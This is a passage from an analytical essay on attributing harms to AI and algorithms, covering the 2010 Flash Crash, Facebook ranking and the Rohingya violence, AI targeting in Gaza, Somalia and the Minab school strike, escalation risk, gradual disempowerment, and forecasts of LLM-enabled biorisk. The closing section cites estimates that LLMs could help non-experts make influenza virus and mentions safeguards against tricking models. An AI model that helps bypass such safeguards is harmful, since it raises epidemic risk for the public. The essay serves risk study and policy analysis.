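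*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used the exchange's confidential record of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, which identified the accounts on both sides. From more than 15,000 accounts, they classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. These 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, or more than 6,000 when combined with slower intermediaries. Between 2:32 p.m. and the trading pause on 6 May, long-term investors sold 33,944 more contracts than other long-term investors bought.

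That excess nearly equals the 35,000 contracts Waddell & Reed sold in those minutes. If every other order had stayed the same, removing the sale would have removed the whole imbalance. This is good evidence that the sale was a but-for cause, but not proof, because other traders would have behaved differently in a calmer market.

The main finding of Kirilenko and colleagues was that the relationship between high-frequency traders' purchases and price movements did not change significantly as prices fell, whereas the relationship for slower intermediaries did. This counts against the idea that high-frequency traders caused the crash by suddenly changing their strategy. It does not rule out that they contributed, because the study compared their trading that day with their own trading on the three previous days, not with a market without them. A strategy that does little harm on an ordinary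 day can amplify a fall when someone else is selling 35,000 contracts. On all four days, these traders often bought just before prices rose and sold just before they fell.

Kirilenko and colleagues drew no causal conclusion from the relationship, because traders both respond to prices and move them. Their work was also not fully independent of the official report, since several of them had worked for the CFTC and the report relied partly on an early version of their analysis.

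### The case against Navinder Sarao

Kirilenko and colleagues also had records only of completed trades, so they could not detect "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. This limit became important in April 2015, when US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing.

According to the government, Sarao used a program to place large sell orders slightly above the market price. Other traders would see what looked like heavy selling and lower their own prices. The civil complaint, as summarised by the CAIA Association, alleged that his orders made up as much as 40% of all active sell orders on some days. In this account, the algorithm was mainly a background condition that made the market look weaker before and during Waddell & Reed's sale.

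Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested the allegation in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title. They obtained a record, timed to the millisecond, of every change at the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini order book, the list of unfilled orders. Sell orders greatly outnumbered buy orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices some distance from the market. On the sample days they studied, imbalances at those distances had almost no relationship with later prices. They concluded that Sarao was probably not a but-for cause, and that a nervous market and the size and method of Waddell & Reed's sale were enough to explain the crash.

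They added that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen that his orders would cause it. Lawyers make the same distinction between a but-for cause and a proximate cause. Sarao's alleged spoofing continued until 2015 without causing another crash like that of May 2010, so it was clearly not sufficient alone. It could still have interacted with the large sale.

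Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, so no trial tested the experts' competing claims. Neither offence requires proof that the defendant caused a crash.

### Why complete records did not yield one cause

Flash Crash investigators knew from trading data who had sold, how much and in what order, whereas the commissioners who studied 2008 could not agree even on the number of risky mortgages. But the data recorded only what traders did. To learn what an algorithm would have done if Waddell & Reed had sold more slowly, analysts need its code or a way to run it, and Aldrich and colleagues had neither. They acknowledged that some algorithms might have been monitoring imbalances far from the market price, in which case Sarao's orders could have driven other traders away. Nobody could rule this out from the order book.

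The day of the Flash Crash was compared with 9 August 2011, when the market was under similar stress and the exchange handled a record number of messages, but there was no flash crash. Heavy message traffic alone was therefore not enough to cause one. But the two days differed in many ways, so this single comparison can't isolate any other cause.

The recovery is as hard to explain as the fall. The official report attributed it to the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause in the public data feed for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, where prices became increasingly out of date as the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed started to label the late trades as delayed, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have stopped buying because they could not trust the data, then returned when they could. Or the delay may just have been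 a symptom of frantic trading. The pause may also have allowed the feed to recover, in which case the pause and the feed's recovery both helped prices recover. Aldrich and colleagues called this part of their work preliminary.

They also built a simulation in which the probability of a flash crash depends on the ratio between high-frequency traders who use up available orders and investors who trade on the value of shares. Here algorithms are a background condition. In a market close enough to collapse, any of millions of trades might have been the trigger, much as any skier might set off Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche. A regulator would then prevent more crashes by changing the mix of traders, or by pausing trading earlier, than by identifying the order that started one.

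### Records for a crisis involving AI

The 2010 records identified accounts, but not the software that made each decision. This would be a serious gap in a crisis involving AI, because many firms could be using the same model. Suppose 20 funds use the same model, and it responds to bad news by selling 5,000 contracts for each of them. Together they sell 100,000 contracts, but the market can absorb only 60,000 before prices collapse. If any one fund had not sold, the others would still have sold 95,000, so no single fund is a but-for cause of the collapse. The shared model may be one, but a list of accounts would show only 20 apparently unrelated sellers.

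Hennessey and colleagues described a similar pattern in the 2008 crisis, when unconnected financial companies failed at about the same time because they had all bet on housing. They called this a common shock and distinguished it from contagion, in which one company's failure brings down others. This distinction is useful for AI because limiting the size of each fund might contain contagion but would do little if all the funds still sold at once.

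To tell whether a shared model was responsible, investigators would need to know which model and version produced each order, what information and instructions it had received, and which orders it had cancelled. They could then give the same inputs to other models and to human traders. If those models and traders sold just as much, the news would explain the selling better than the choice of model. If they sold much less, investigators would still need a simulation like the one Aldrich and colleagues built to estimate how the rest of the market would have reacted to smaller sales. The result would depend on what the investigators assumed about the other traders.

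## What recommendation algorithms contributed to the violence in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in the west of the country. Soldiers killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. For most people in Myanmar, using the internet meant using Facebook, where a recommendation algorithm determined much of what they saw. Such algorithms rank posts, usually by how likely each user is to react to them.

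People who blame Facebook may mean that it hosted incitement to violence, that its algorithm amplified the incitement, or that the amplification led to killings. The evidence for hosting is very strong. The evidence for amplification is mostly indirect, and the evidence that amplification led to killings is thin.

### Hosting, amplification and killings

*Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) is a report by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence for trials. It examined 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017. The army ran these pages or had links to them, according to Solomon's *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (2026). More than 10,000 pieces of hate speech appeared on 36 of them, and the commander-in-chief's office alone had about 2.9 million followers. Facebook did not remove the pages until August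 2018.

Facebook, now called Meta, has largely conceded this point. It admitted in 2018 that it had been "too slow to act", as Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) recounts. That year it also published *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), which it had commissioned from BSR, a non-profit consultancy. The assessment describes a minority of users who sought to incite offline violence, in a country where most people were still learning to judge what they read online. According to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), the company presents itself as a neutral platform that moderated too little and that malicious people misused. On this account, the right baseline is the same Facebook with better moderators.

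Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) implies a different baseline, a Facebook that did not rank posts to hold users' attention. Amnesty concluded, partly from internal company research, that Facebook's algorithms had "substantially contributed" to the atrocities. In 2016 the company's researchers wrote of extremism that "our recommendation systems grow the problem". A 2020 analysis found that more than 70% of the views of one video by Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim preaching, came from Facebook suggesting it to people who were watching something else. But the 2016 research was not about Myanmar, and the 2020 analysis came three years after the killings.

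To measure amplification in 2017, researchers would need to know how many views each post received and how many it would have received without ranking. If ranking tripled a post's views, it would account for two-thirds of them. The army's pages had millions of followers, many of whom would have seen the posts in any kind of feed. Facebook (2018) says in a later update to its statement on the BSR assessment that it has begun giving UN investigators data it preserved in 2018, but there is no public estimate of how many views ranking added in Myanmar.

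Research on Twitter makes it likely that recommendation algorithms amplified hostile posts in Myanmar to some extent. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 46% of those the algorithm chose expressed hostility towards an opposing group, compared with 38% of those in the chronological feed.

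The link to killings is the hardest to establish. Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar, said in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). He said it had contributed to "acrimony and dissension and conflict" among the public, which is different from killings by an army. The mission's report later that year was more cautious. It called social media's role significant and Facebook's response slow and ineffective, but said that how far posts had led to real-world violence still needed independent and thorough examination.

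Most of the killers were soldiers under orders. Posts could have contributed to their violence by influencing commanders, making soldiers more willing to obey, or persuading the public to accept the operations. The posts could also have drawn civilians into the attacks. The army's effort to run so many pages suggests that officers thought propaganda was useful, but it is weak evidence that they were right.

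Myanmar's army had also driven out about 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991–92, before Facebook arrived in 2011. Facebook was therefore not necessary for a mass expulsion. But the 2017 expulsion was about three times as large, and it might not have reached that scale without Facebook.

The link between posts and deaths is more direct in the 2014 riot in Mandalay. A false story that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook, crowds gathered, and two men died. Amnesty International notes that the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook because of its part in the violence. The riot ended, but the authorities had also imposed a curfew, so the block may have made no difference.

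### How the courts ruled

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, ruled on 19 November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide. This was the court's first such ruling against any state, according to *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026). According to Solomon, the judges treated the army's hate campaign, including its use of Facebook, as circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent. They held that the campaign, together with discriminatory laws, had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". This describes a contributing cause but doesn't estimate how much it contributed.

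The judges voted fourteen to one to reject the separate claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide. They accepted that the posts encouraged violence and hatred, but were not satisfied that the people who wrote them had the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya or had directly called for genocide. So even the claim that Facebook hosted incitement depends on the definition of incitement. The court has no jurisdiction over companies and made no finding about Meta's conduct.

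Two Rohingya women sued Meta in the United States, seeking at least $150 billion on behalf of a larger group. They argued that Facebook was a defective product because it rewarded hateful posts with attention, which encouraged users to write more of them. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case because the women had missed a two-year filing deadline.

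In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on another ground. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law of 1996, bars claims that treat an online company as the publisher of what other people post. Under the court's earlier decisions, recommending posts counts as publishing them. A company loses this protection if it makes a "material contribution" to the unlawful content. The judges found no such contribution because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts.

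"Contribution" has a narrower meaning here than in causal attribution. An algorithm that boosts every angry post by the same amount can still increase the amount of hatred people see. The Ninth Circuit assumed for the appeal that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and did not decide whether Facebook had caused any violence.

All three judges thought their court's precedents had stretched Section 230 too far. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge Fletcher, would treat a recommendation as the company's own message. Another federal appeals court did so in 2024 and allowed a claim against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl. The Rohingya plaintiffs have asked the full court to rehear their case, and Meta opposes the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. If they won a rehearing, they would still have to overcome the missed deadline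 and then prove causation.

### Experiments on feeds

Researchers can test how ranking affects individual users by changing the feeds of a randomly chosen group. Meta and a group of outside academics ran the largest such experiments during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users who were given a chronological feed for three months with users who kept the usual ranked feed, in samples of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

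Facebook users with a chronological feed spent much less time on the site. The share of uncivil posts in their feeds fell by almost half, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by about two-thirds, so ranking had been spreading one kind of harmful content and holding back another. Their political attitudes, including their hostility to the other party and how extreme their views on issues were, did not change significantly.

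Two related experiments had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that showing some of 23,377 users about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources had no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that paying people to stop using one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the vote had little or no effect on their hostility to the other party.

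The comparison group in the chronological-feed experiment may not have had a typical feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency changes around the election to limit misinformation. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed partly with an unusually cautious algorithm instead of the usual one.

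Newer experiments have found effects. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, without needing the platform's cooperation. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, it moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down. On a scale from 0 to 100, users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers estimated that American attitudes usually take about three years to change by two points.

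*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Users who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not become less conservative. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

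This asymmetry affects how to interpret the 2020 studies, which removed ranking for people who had used it for years. If ranking changes whom people follow, removing it for three months will not reveal the effect it had earlier.

### From individual users to a whole society

An experiment on individuals also misses any effect that reaches both groups. Suppose ten years of ranked feeds have made everyone in a country ten points more hostile to a minority. One point comes from each person's own feed. The other nine come from friends, politicians and newspapers, whose behaviour the feeds have also changed. Researchers who give some users a different feed would detect at most one of the ten points, because both groups still have the same friends, politicians and newspapers. But they would get the same result if an economic crisis, rather than the feeds, had caused the other nine.

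Averages can also hide the people most likely to be violent. If a feed made one user in 10,000 willing to join a mob, a sample of 23,000 would include about two, too few to notice. A country with 20 million users would have 2,000. As with Russian heatwaves, a small change in the average can make extreme cases much more common.

These arguments show only that a large effect on society is possible. A short experiment can also overstate the effect of a feed, since a change of two points after ten days may fade within a month. The setting matters too, because American voters in 2020 had many other sources of news, and Facebook employed many moderators who could read their posts. The Rohingya plaintiffs allege that users in Myanmar could not even report a dangerous post in Burmese.

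Comparing whole communities avoids some of these problems. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) studied a radio station that urged its listeners to attack Tutsi during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby, which created comparison groups by accident. The broadcasts accounted for an estimated 51,000 perpetrators, about 10% of the total. They also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, an indirect effect that was larger than the direct one and that an experiment on individual listeners would have missed.

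Suppose, for illustration, that Facebook posts also accounted for 10% of the participation in Myanmar's violence, and that their effect was proportional to their views. If ranking was responsible for two-thirds of those views, it would account for about 7% of the participation, and the other 3% would have happened even with a chronological feed. Neither the 10% nor the two-thirds is known for Myanmar, and a real estimate would need evidence for both.

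Mobile networks reached different parts of Myanmar at different times, so researchers could attempt a similar comparison there. It might show whether Facebook drew civilians into the violence, but it would miss any influence on the generals, because their orders applied to places with and without coverage.

### Decline without an event

The violence in Myanmar was a particular catastrophe to explain, but some researchers worry about political decline so slow that no single event marks it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the usual "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes it in one overwhelming event. In Kasirzadeh's alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up and worsen one another until they pass a critical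 threshold. A society in that condition might then collapse after a shock it would once have survived.

Investigators of such a collapse could easily blame the shock, which might have nothing to do with AI. In the terms used for the Flash Crash, AI would be the background condition and the shock the trigger. Many of the harms Kasirzadeh describes usually count as ethical or social problems, so analysts who study only extreme risks may not measure them.

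*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a structural risk that requires neither a shock nor a hostile AI system. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without people. A government that depends on its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

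If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, even if elections continue. The decline can then reinforce itself. Companies that replace their workers become richer and can spend more on influencing laws, which may make it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental progress alone could cause people to lose control in this way, and that the loss could become permanent.

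No single decision to replace a worker or an official would be a but-for cause of the outcome, but all of them together would be, as with the 20 funds that used the same model.

Both accounts are hard to test. Trust in government, wages and voter turnout can fall for many reasons, including recessions, corruption and ageing populations, but a supporter of either account can blame AI for any fall. If there is no fall, the supporter can say that the decline has not started yet, so neither account gives guidance about what to expect.

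*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts and points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may be wrong, because AI depends on power stations, chip factories and stable trade, which a society with failing institutions might struggle to maintain. In that case, a decline caused by AI would also slow AI's development.

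A supporter can reply that researchers can test each step of the argument long before any collapse. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers' share of national income should fall furthest where AI replaces the most labour. Governments that come to rely less on taxing wages should then become less responsive to what most voters want. If neither happens after AI has taken over a large part of the work, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data collection. Forecasters can also predict how far an institution will decline without naming a cause, but those forecasts won't show how much of the decline AI caused.

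Researchers have used the spread of an earlier technology, mobile internet, to study a slow political change. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of mobile internet coverage from 2008 to 2017. Approval of governments fell in regions that gained coverage, compared with regions that did not.

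A study of AI could copy this design. Suppose trust in government falls from 60% to 50% in regions that adopt AI early, and from 60% to 54% in regions that adopt it late. AI explains the extra 4-point drop in the early regions if trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. The 6-point drop that both groups share could come from other causes, or from effects of AI that spread between regions, as the effects of Rwandan radio spread between villages.

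The mobile internet study also shows why a fall in trust is a poor measure of decline. Approval fell only where governments did not censor the internet, partly because people learned about real corruption. Citizens who trust a corrupt government less may be gaining influence over it. To test gradual disempowerment, researchers would need to measure whether governments still do what their citizens want, which is harder than asking citizens whether they approve.

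## What AI-assisted targeting contributed to deaths in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel and killed about 1,200 people. Israel responded by bombing and then invading Gaza. By 1 December more than 15,000 people had died there, most of them women and children, according to Common Dreams. Journalists reported that Israel's army was using AI to choose what and whom to bomb. The link between software and killing is much more direct here than in Myanmar, but it is still hard to say how many deaths the software caused.

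### What the systems reportedly did

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings to bomb. Lavender marks people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to The Conversation, a third system called Where's Daddy? alerts the army when a person marked by Lavender returns home, often to their family.

Much of the public evidence comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote for the magazine +972. His *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023) described the Gospel, and his *'Lavender'* (2024) relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war.

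| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Analysts once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and an AI system found 100 a day | Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, and an anonymous source |
| The Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 targets in 10 to 12 days | Tal Mimran, a legal scholar who had worked on targeting for the government |
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Anonymous officers |
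| Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases | Anonymous officers |
| Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target | One anonymous officer |
| The number of civilians the army would accept killing to hit a senior official rose from dozens to hundreds | One anonymous source |

The army denied using AI to identify militants. It said in 2024 that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Even under that rule, officers could have spent only 20 seconds examining each target. Records of how long each review took could show whether they did.

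### What human approval changed

The officers said a person authorised each strike, so that approval was a but-for cause of the strike. Lavender's recommendation could also be a but-for cause, even if a court held that the officer's decision broke the chain of causation.

Human approval makes a difference only if officers sometimes refuse. According to Abraham, one officer said that humans often acted as a "rubber stamp" and mainly checked that the target was male. That check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name.

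Short reviews also made the scale possible. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 people in about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take more than 18 years of full-time work. If 10% of the list was wrong, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not bomb everyone it listed. Human analysts selecting 50 targets a year with the same error rate would wrongly select five people a year.

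### Would one strike have happened anyway?

Lavender's contribution to a strike depends on how the target came to the army's attention. If Lavender marked a commander whom analysts had followed for years, the army would probably have attacked him anyway. If it marked a junior member whom no analyst had noticed, its recommendation was probably a but-for cause of the strike. Suppose Where's Daddy? alerted the army that a commander was at home, and that without the alert the army would have killed him on the road. The alert is then a but-for cause of his family's deaths but not of his own.

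One of the clearest examples of a single strike comes from Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid on the leader of Islamic State. Project Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two farm workers and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were on their way home. If this account is right, the attack would probably not have happened without Maven. But Maven's role became public only this year, through a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

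### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Kochavi said the army first used the system in May 2021, during an 11-day conflict. At 100 targets a day, it would have found 1,100, as many as analysts had previously found in 22 years. Keeping up that rate for a full year would produce 730 times as many targets as analysts used to find in a year, but that figure exaggerates the change because much more intelligence arrives during a war.

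The army also had more people looking for targets. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* explains that a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts built up a bank of targets before any war, because there had been a shortage of them. Mimran estimated in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) that 20 officers might find 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. At that rate, 400 people would find three to seven a day. Extra staff could explain part of the increase, but not most of it.

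The earlier shortage suggests that the supply of targets used to limit how much the army bombed. Suppose the army starts a war with 500 targets and attacks 50 a day, half of the 100 that Kochavi mentioned. It uses up those 500 in ten days. If analysts without AI find five new targets a day, the army can then attack only five a day. Software that lets it continue at 50 accounts for 90% of the strikes from then on.

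As with other class-level attributions, nobody could say which deaths make up the 90%, because nobody knows which five of each day's targets the analysts would have found.

Removing one recommendation has a different effect from removing the whole system. It can change who dies without changing how many die. If the software lists 100 targets in a day and the army bombs 50, officers who drop one house from the list can bomb another, killing people there instead of the family in the first house.

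The 90% also depends on the assumption that an army short of targets would bomb less. It might instead accept weaker evidence for each target or bomb whole districts, as air forces did long before AI. In that case, removing the software might not reduce the death toll.

### Software or rules?

A rival explanation is that commanders' willingness to kill civilians mattered more than the software. Abraham, in a 2023 investigation, named both permissive airstrikes and AI as reasons the war was so deadly, and Suchman also emphasises the combination. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) summarises anonymous claims that there was "an element of revenge" in the bombing, which would be a human motive for loosening the rules.

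An invented example shows how the two causes could interact. An army finds 10 targets a day without AI and 100 with it. Under a strict limit on civilian deaths, it can attack 20% of the targets, and each strike kills one civilian on average. Under a loose limit, it can attack 80%, and each strike kills five on average. The table gives civilian deaths per day.

| | Strict limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|
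| Without AI | 2 | 40 |
| With AI | 20 | 400 |

Restoring the strict limit would prevent 380 of the 400 deaths (95%), and removing AI would prevent 360 (90%). The rules matter slightly more, but most of the deaths require both the looser limit and AI, as with asbestos and smoking.

Comparing two wars gives the rival explanation some support. In the 11-day war of May 2021, about 250 Palestinians died, or about 23 a day. Between 7 October and 1 December 2023, about 270 died a day on average. The army had AI targeting in both wars, so having it was not enough to produce the higher toll. But Lavender's role, Israel's war aims and the ground invasion also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules.

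Somalia presents the same difficulty. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm there. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, counted 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026).

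At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for about 19. Neither number measures the effect of AI, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi concluded that establishing AI's role across enough cases was "nigh impossible".

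### The school in Minab

The best-documented recent dispute about AI's part in a deadly strike concerns Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of a US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts range from about 150 to 182.

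A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for a neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. It concluded that US forces had aimed at the building and had recklessly failed to verify what it was. A finding of recklessness concerns responsibility, and the strike could have been reckless with or without AI.

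Pentagon investigators submitted their findings in April to US Central Command, which ran the campaign, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not published them by late November, but officials described them to Bloomberg. The school stood on former military land, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a separate system (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and no one on that staff reviewed the site.

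AI mattered mainly because it made targeting faster. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, let staff do in minutes work that had taken hours. How much it contributed to the strike depends on the baseline used for comparison.

| Imagined change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The 2019 correction reaches the main database | The school is not a target |
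| Civilian-protection staff review the site | They may notice the playground in satellite images |
| Analysts work without Maven but have more time | They may compare old and new images, or may trust the database |
| Maven checks for contradictory intelligence | It may flag the school, if it can read the analyst's note |

Erfan's article, whose headline blames AI, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* both describe outdated intelligence. Semafor notes that human reviewers with the same information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared satellite images from different years. This is a good argument that the error could have happened without AI, but a weaker one that AI made no difference, because analysts in a hurry have less time to compare images.

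Accounts also conflict about warnings. Erfan writes that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and that it did not do so for the school. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the targeting platform contained alerts. Both accounts could be true if the alerts covered the age of a record but not contradictions between records. If officials dismissed a clear alert about the school, better software might not have prevented the strike. Maven's logs should show what appeared on the officials' screens.

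The role of each AI system is unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day from inside Maven. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision about the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He may well be right, but the strike still might not have happened without the software's recommendation.

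Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data, though it later added a way for Maven to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Central Command's practical alternative to the AI it had used in February was evidently different AI rather than no AI.

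### How AI could start or escalate a war

AI could help cause a war by leading a government to expect a quick victory. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month. By July their commander had reportedly said the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November.

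This is evidence that striking more targets did not bring victory, but not that AI caused the war. To find out whether it did, historians would need the briefings Trump received before he ordered the attack. These might show how quickly planners expected to win, how much their forecast depended on Maven, and whether Trump would have accepted a slower campaign. If he decided to attack before seeing any such forecast, AI may have affected how the United States fought but not its decision to go to war.

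During a crisis, a mistaken strike or a false warning could provoke retaliation. People make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of a US warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by the overwhelmed crew, and the disaster did not lead to a wider war. To attribute an escalation to AI, investigators would therefore have to show that AI made the mistake more likely and that the other side escalated because of it. Showing the second requires the other government's records, because if it ordered its attack before the mistake, the mistake did not cause the attack.

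Suppose an AI warning system falsely reports incoming missiles and a president orders a counterattack within five minutes. Investigators could run the same version of the system on the same sensor data 100 times and show the data to 100 human analysts. If the system raises the alarm 90 times and only 10 analysts do, AI was probably a but-for cause of the alarm. Investigators would still need to establish whether the president would have attacked without the alarm. Nobody can rerun that decision, so they would need evidence such as minutes of the meeting, earlier orders and a record of who saw the alarm.

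AI could also raise the risk of war without appearing in any such log. If a state fears that an enemy's AI can find its hidden nuclear missiles, the danger that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, it might put its forces on higher alert. The relevant evidence would then be the state's military assessments from before the crisis and any changes in alert levels that they caused.

Wars between major powers are too rare to calculate a rate from, but false alarms and mistaken strikes are more common. Armed forces could record which of these involved AI, and which errors AI helped them catch. Researchers would still have to estimate how often such mistakes lead to war.

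## What forecasts attribute to AI in a human-caused epidemic

Human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people are too rare for anyone to measure how AI changes their frequency, but forecasters can estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely such an epidemic was in 2028. They also estimated how the risk would change if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached certain levels of ability by early 2026.

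| Scenario | Yearly risk (median expert) | Share of risk attributed to the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | 0.3% | |
| LLMs match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 80% |
| LLMs enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 76% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 25% |

The last column applies the climate scientists' formula, 1 − P₀/P₁, with 0.3% as P₀. If the medians are right and the ability causes the whole difference, 10,000 years like 2028 would contain about 30 of these epidemics without the ability and 150 with it. The 80% is the additional 120 divided by the 150. It is not AI's share of the deaths, because the formula counts an epidemic that kills 100,000 people the same as one that kills 100 million.

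The safeguards in the last row include protections against tricking models into giving dangerous answers, and a law that makes sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Together they remove 68% of the risk in that scenario, which is an estimate of how much risk policy could still avoid. Some of that reduction may not come from undoing AI's contribution, since screening would also stop attackers who had never used a chatbot.

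### What the 0.3% includes

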